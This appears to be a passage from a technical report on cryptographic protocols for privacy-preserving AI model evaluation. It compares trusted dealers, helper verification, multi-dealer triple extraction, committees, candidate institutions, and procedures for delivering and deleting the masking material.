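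*VirtualIdentity* (2018), a system for profiling users privately, uses a simple version with one trusted server. The server draws two related sets of random data, gives one to each party and takes no further part. The parties can choose their inputs much later. If the server is honest, protocols of this kind can be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A future attack on LPN would therefore not expose a test that used only dealt triples. FSS keys lack this advantage because they rely on a pseudorandom generator.

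A dealer that supplies ordinary triples only needs to know how many to make. SIGMA's dealer needs more information because the key for one gate also contains the mask for the next, so the developer would have to give the dealer the model's architecture and the maximum answer length the parties will allow.

On its own, the dealer learns nothing about the weights or the questions, and the rivals can encrypt their connection so that the dealer can't listen in. But either rival already has the opened values, so it needs only the dealer's masks to read the other's secrets. It could get them by bribing one of the dealer's employees or breaking into the dealer's computers. Even years after the test, a copy of the masks would expose every past session that used them if the rival had recorded the opened values.

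In PermLLM, Zheng and colleagues' system, a third party that colluded with the user could reveal the weights. It could also help the user restore the original order of the intermediate values, because it knows how the developer shuffles them.

A copy of the masks could be worth a lot to a competitor. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that outside evaluations need privacy for both sides, put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, which gives a rough idea of the masks' possible value.

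### Checking a helper's work

Muth and Katzenbeisser (2022), in *Assisted MPC*, propose a helper party that carries out the offline phase for the others. They prove that the protocols keep their security guarantees and give three examples of who or what the helper could be in practice. *Asterisk* (2024), another protocol with a helper, prepares its material 228 to 288 times as fast as the best protocol that has to work when most parties are dishonest.

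*Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues, 2024) describes AUXILIATOR, in which the helper may be malicious but the two main parties are semi-honest. The helper takes part only in the offline phase, unless it has inputs or receives results of its own. For a weight matrix and one token, the protocol works roughly as follows.

1. The helper shares a short secret key with each party. They use these keys to generate the masks, so nobody has to send them.
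2. The helper multiplies the weight mask by the token's mask and splits the product. One party generates its share from a key, and the helper sends the other share to the other party.
3. The helper does the same with a second token mask and the same weight mask.
4. The two parties choose a random number that the helper doesn't know and use the second product to test the first.

The parties add extra bits to their numbers during the test because the ordinary version fails modulo a power of two. With 40 extra bits, a wrong product passes less than once in a trillion tries. The parties can test a whole batch at once by comparing a single hash.

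Brüggemann and colleagues' formulas give 213 KB of offline traffic for a product with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix if the parties use 64-bit numbers with 40 extra bits, compared with 33 KB without the test. For all the weight matrices in Llama2-7B, the test raises offline traffic from about 11 MB to 65 MB per token. A different test, based on zero-knowledge proofs, adds almost no traffic but requires more computing.

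This is small compared with the 1.4 GB or more of FSS keys that SIGMA needs for each token, and the test doesn't work on those keys. ARIANN's method of opening a random sample does work on them, but it is weak against a dealer that changes only a few. If the parties open 10% of the keys, they miss a single bad one 90% of the time.

The parties can do better by testing whole sets. Suppose the dealer prepares 200 sets of FSS keys for 100 questions, each set from its own short random seed, and gives the parties a hash of every set. The parties pick 100 sets at random, ask for their seeds, regenerate those sets and compare the hashes. They use the other 100 sets for the questions. If ten of the 200 sets contained a bad key, this check would miss all ten about once in 1,300 tries. It would miss a single bad set half the time. At SIGMA's speed, one graphics processor could generate the 200 sets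 in about 12 hours, and the dealer would only have to deliver half of them. The matrix triples would need the sacrifice test instead, because all the sets share one weight mask and opening it would expose the weights.

None of these tests stops a leak. Brüggemann and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which the helper passes what it knows to another party, and they cite a proof that no three-party protocol can fully protect against this. In their main example, the helper is a client that wants a customer's credit score. The client has no reason to leak, because doing so would expose its own data. An outside dealer has no data in the computation, so it lacks this deterrent.

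### Why two dealers' triples don't add up

The rivals can't avoid relying on a single dealer just by adding a triple from one dealer to a triple from another. Each dealer would know only half of every mask, but the sum wouldn't be a triple.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Dealer 2 | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Sum | 10 | 9 | 43 |

The product of 10 and 9 is 90. The missing 47 is the sum of the cross terms, 3·4 and 7·5. Neither dealer can calculate these terms alone, because each combines one dealer's number with the other's.

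FSS keys have a similar problem. Suppose one dealer's keys hide a function that returns 1 at position r₁, and the other's hide one that returns 1 at r₂. If the parties add their results, they get a function that returns 1 at both positions, but they need one that returns 1 only at r₁ + r₂.

The two dealers could jointly calculate the cross terms using OT, homomorphic encryption or the OLEs that *ORQ* (2025), a system for analyzing private data, uses to build its triples. But the dealers would then be doing the same work that the rivals were trying to avoid. Clever arithmetic can't avoid this work, because if one dealer sided with the developer and the other with the evaluator, there would again be two opposing groups, and two groups that share no material to begin with can't make triples without a computational assumption.

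Arithmetic is enough when there are three dealers. *Perfectly-Secure Synchronous MPC with Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2022) has every party deal its own triples and then extracts new ones that an attacker doesn't know. The numbers above can illustrate the smallest case. The first factors, 3 and 7, lie on a line that continues with 11 and 15, and the second factors, 5 and 4, lie on a line that continues with 3 and 2. Their products are 15, 28, 33 and 30. These lie on a quadratic curve, so the first three determine the fourth.

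1. The parties calculate shares of 11 = 2·7 − 3 and 3 = 2·4 − 5 without exchanging anything.
2. They use the third dealer's triple to multiply these and get shares of 33.
3. They calculate shares of 15 = 3·7 − 2·3 and 2 = 3·4 − 2·5, and of their product, 30 = 15 − 3·28 + 3·33.

The parties keep 15, 2 and 30 as their new triple. Dealers 1 and 2 each know one point on each line. Dealer 3 could learn another point if it saw the values the parties opened in step 2. One point doesn't determine a line, so no single dealer can work out the new triple, even if it colludes with one of the rivals, but two dealers together can.

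The parties should test each dealer's triples before combining them, because a single wrong product would make the result wrong. They also have to work modulo a prime. Modulo 64, for example, dealer 2 could tell whether 3·7 − 2a₁ is odd or even without knowing a₁, the first dealer's number.

If the parties start with an odd number N of triples and the attacker may know t of them, the parties can extract (N + 1)/2 − t new triples. With five dealers, one of them dishonest, they get two good triples for every five they start with. The method also works for matrices. If every dealer keeps its own weight mask fixed, the combined mask stays fixed too, so the parties can still reuse it for every token.

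### A committee that makes the material together

*When It's All Just Too Much* (Scholl, Smart and Wood, 2017) examines how the parties can outsource the whole offline phase to a separate group or to a few of the parties themselves. *Reducing Communication Costs in Multi-Party Computation* (Wood, 2019) presents this outsourcing as a way to help clients whose computers are too weak to run the phase themselves.

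The committee members run a protocol such as SPDZ, which gives each of them shares of a, b and c. They must then convert these into shares for the two rivals. In the simplest method, each member splits its share into two random pieces and sends one to each rival. The table shows this for the mask a = 20, with numbers that wrap around at 64.

| | Member's share | Piece for the developer | Piece for the evaluator |
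|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 12 | 40 | 36 |
| Member 2 | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Member 3 | 22 | 48 | 38 |
| Sum mod 64 | 20 | 33 | 51 |

The developer and the evaluator now hold 33 and 51, the same shares as in the first Beaver example. If members 1 and 2 told the developer everything they knew, it would still lack the 22 and couldn't calculate the mask.

If the triples have tags, the members reshare the tags and the tag key in the same way. *On Efficient Instantiations of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Practice* deals with the related problem of keeping tags valid when the group of parties changes during a computation.

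The protection a committee offers depends on who chooses its members. *A New Paradigm for Server-Aided MPC* develops a framework in which each party's privacy depends on the servers it has chosen itself. Its two protocols only show that this is possible, and it leaves practical speed to later work. SPDZ already gives a similar guarantee when each rival picks one member of a two-member committee, since each rival's secrets are safe as long as its own member is honest.

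The developer should assume that the evaluator's member will help the evaluator, so the next table lists who else would have to help the evaluator read the weights. Likewise, the evaluator should assume that the developer's member will help the developer try to read the questions.

| Source of the triples | Whom the evaluator would need | Traffic to make one triple |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral dealer | the dealer | almost none |
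| Two members, one chosen by each rival | the developer's own member | 6.9 kbit |
| Two chosen members and one neutral | the neutral member | 0.9 kbit |
| Three neutral members | any two of them | 0.9 kbit |

The 6.9-kilobit figure is for LowGear 2.0. The 0.9-kilobit figure is Brüggemann and colleagues' count for SWIFT, a three-party protocol that tolerates one malicious party, again with 64-bit numbers and 40 extra bits. SWIFT is much more efficient to run because it avoids OT and homomorphic encryption, but any two of its parties together can read everything.

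Adding a neutral third member to a committee of two therefore makes the triples easier to produce but weakens the protection. The developer now has to worry about the neutral member as well as the one it picked. If the neutral member colludes with the evaluator's member, the two of them can reconstruct the masks, so the developer is about as exposed as with a single neutral dealer. The committee is still safer than a single dealer against an outside thief, who would have to break into two organizations to get the masks. For stronger protection from an honest-majority protocol, the rivals need several neutral members.

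A committee of two has to do the same work as the rivals would, so it helps only if its members have more computers or a faster connection. It also can't make SIGMA's keys efficiently, because the members would have to compute every key jointly, as the three vendors' TEEs do in Otak. Committees therefore suit systems that mainly need triples, while a single dealer is still better for the fast FSS systems.

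### Institutions that could do the job

RUSI, a British security think tank, defines a third-party evaluation as one by an organization other than the model's developer (RUSI, 2026). A dealer has to be separate from both the developer and the evaluator. Recent pilots give some idea of which organizations rivals might accept as an intermediary.

Google DeepMind (2026) ran its double-blind evaluations in Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service, so the developer's own company ran the data center and the evaluators relied on the enclave to keep Google out. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were AVERI, an AI evaluation organization, and then Singapore's AI safety institute. The unreleased prompts for the first evaluation came from MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, and the Singapore institute used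 its own for the second. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the PySyft software that handled each side's submissions and approvals.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a smaller pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The institute hosted a set of biology questions, and an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. The test ran in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

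Neither pilot needed a dealer, because an enclave computes on plaintext. The pilots show that these organizations can agree on a procedure, but not how any of them would perform as a dealer, so we have to judge each candidate by reasoning.

A government AI institute is an obvious candidate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct rivals. However, Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A dealer doesn't need access to the model, so a developer might accept an institute as a dealer even if it won't let the institute test its models.

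However, an institute can't be the dealer for its own test, because it would also be the evaluator. It also belongs to a government that may want the weights and may be able to record the rivals' traffic. *Position* notes that people increasingly treat the security of model weights as a matter of national security. A foreign developer would have good reason to refuse an institute as dealer. Three institutes in different countries could each supply triples for the extraction method, so that no government acting alone would learn anything. NIST, the US standards agency, is already working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

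An international body might be more acceptable to rivals from different countries. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined has deployed its auditing software with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and others that works against extremist content online. But an international body's computers would still be in some country and subject to that country's laws, and its staff would come from member states. Being international wouldn't by itself protect the masks, so the rivals should ask who can physically reach the machines.

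A cloud company has plenty of graphics processors and storage, but a dealer for a single test needs little of either. It matters more whether the company also hosts one of the rivals. If the developer rents its machines from the company, the company has the masks and may also be able to read the opened values from the developer's memory. It could then recover the questions and the weights without help from either rival. The rivals would therefore need a cloud company that hosts neither of them and doesn't build competing models, which excludes some of the largest.

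For a one-off test, rivals could most easily agree on a committee with one member chosen by each side, because neither side has to accept the other's choice as neutral, but this option also has the slowest protocol. With a single dealer, the rivals would have to agree on one organization and then closely monitor how it handles the masks.

### Delivering, storing and deleting the material

For 100 questions with 1,000-token answers, each side needs about 304 TB of material from a SIGMA-style dealer. Delivering one side's share would take three days over a 9.4 Gbit/s link or three months over a 305 Mbit/s link. Each side would need 16 disks of 20 TB to store its share.

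Anyone who has both sets of disks can calculate the masks, though one set alone is harmless. If the developer intercepted the evaluator's disks, it would be as bad as if the dealer had leaked them. The dealer should therefore encrypt each set for its recipient, send the two by different couriers and release the decryption keys only after both have arrived intact. It can also give both sides a hash of each set in advance, so that a recipient can detect a swapped or altered disk.

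Until the test, each side has to guard its disks about as carefully as its own secret. Tamper-evident seals would show that somebody had opened a cabinet, but a copied disk looks unchanged, so encryption matters more. Each side should also keep a log of the keys it has used and destroyed.

Deletion at the dealer is the hardest part to verify. A dealer normally generates all the material from a short random seed, and anyone with the seed can regenerate it. A dishonest employee could copy the 32-byte seed onto a slip of paper instead of smuggling out 32 disks, so monitoring how much data leaves the building would not catch the leak.

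Nobody can prove that no copy of a number exists. The rivals can only check the process by which the dealer handles it, for example like this:

1. Both sides inspect a computer with no network connection and no permanent storage except the disks for delivery.
2. The dealer and the two rivals each feed in a secret random number, and the computer combines the three into the seed. This prevents the dealer from using a seed that it agreed on with one side beforehand.
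3. The computer writes the encrypted disks while observers from both sides watch.
4. The observers switch it off, which erases its memory, and destroy any parts that might still hold data.

A TEE could do some of the observers' work by proving that the computer runs a program that never outputs the seed. The rivals would then depend on the chip's resistance to physical attack, as they do with VIGOR-DFA, but this chip could stay in a guarded room that neither rival controls.

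This procedure requires the dealer to produce all the material in one session. If answers run longer than expected and the dealer has to produce more, the observers have to stay or come back.

The developer has more at stake in the dealer's deletion of A than the evaluator does. An evaluator can retire its questions after the test, and a leak would then do little harm. The developer may use the same weights in its products for months and build later models from them. Deleting its own files wouldn't protect the developer, because the evaluator already has W − A and the developer can't check whether the evaluator deletes it. The developer can only make sure that A is gone, so it has the stronger reason to send people to watch the dealer switch the machine off.
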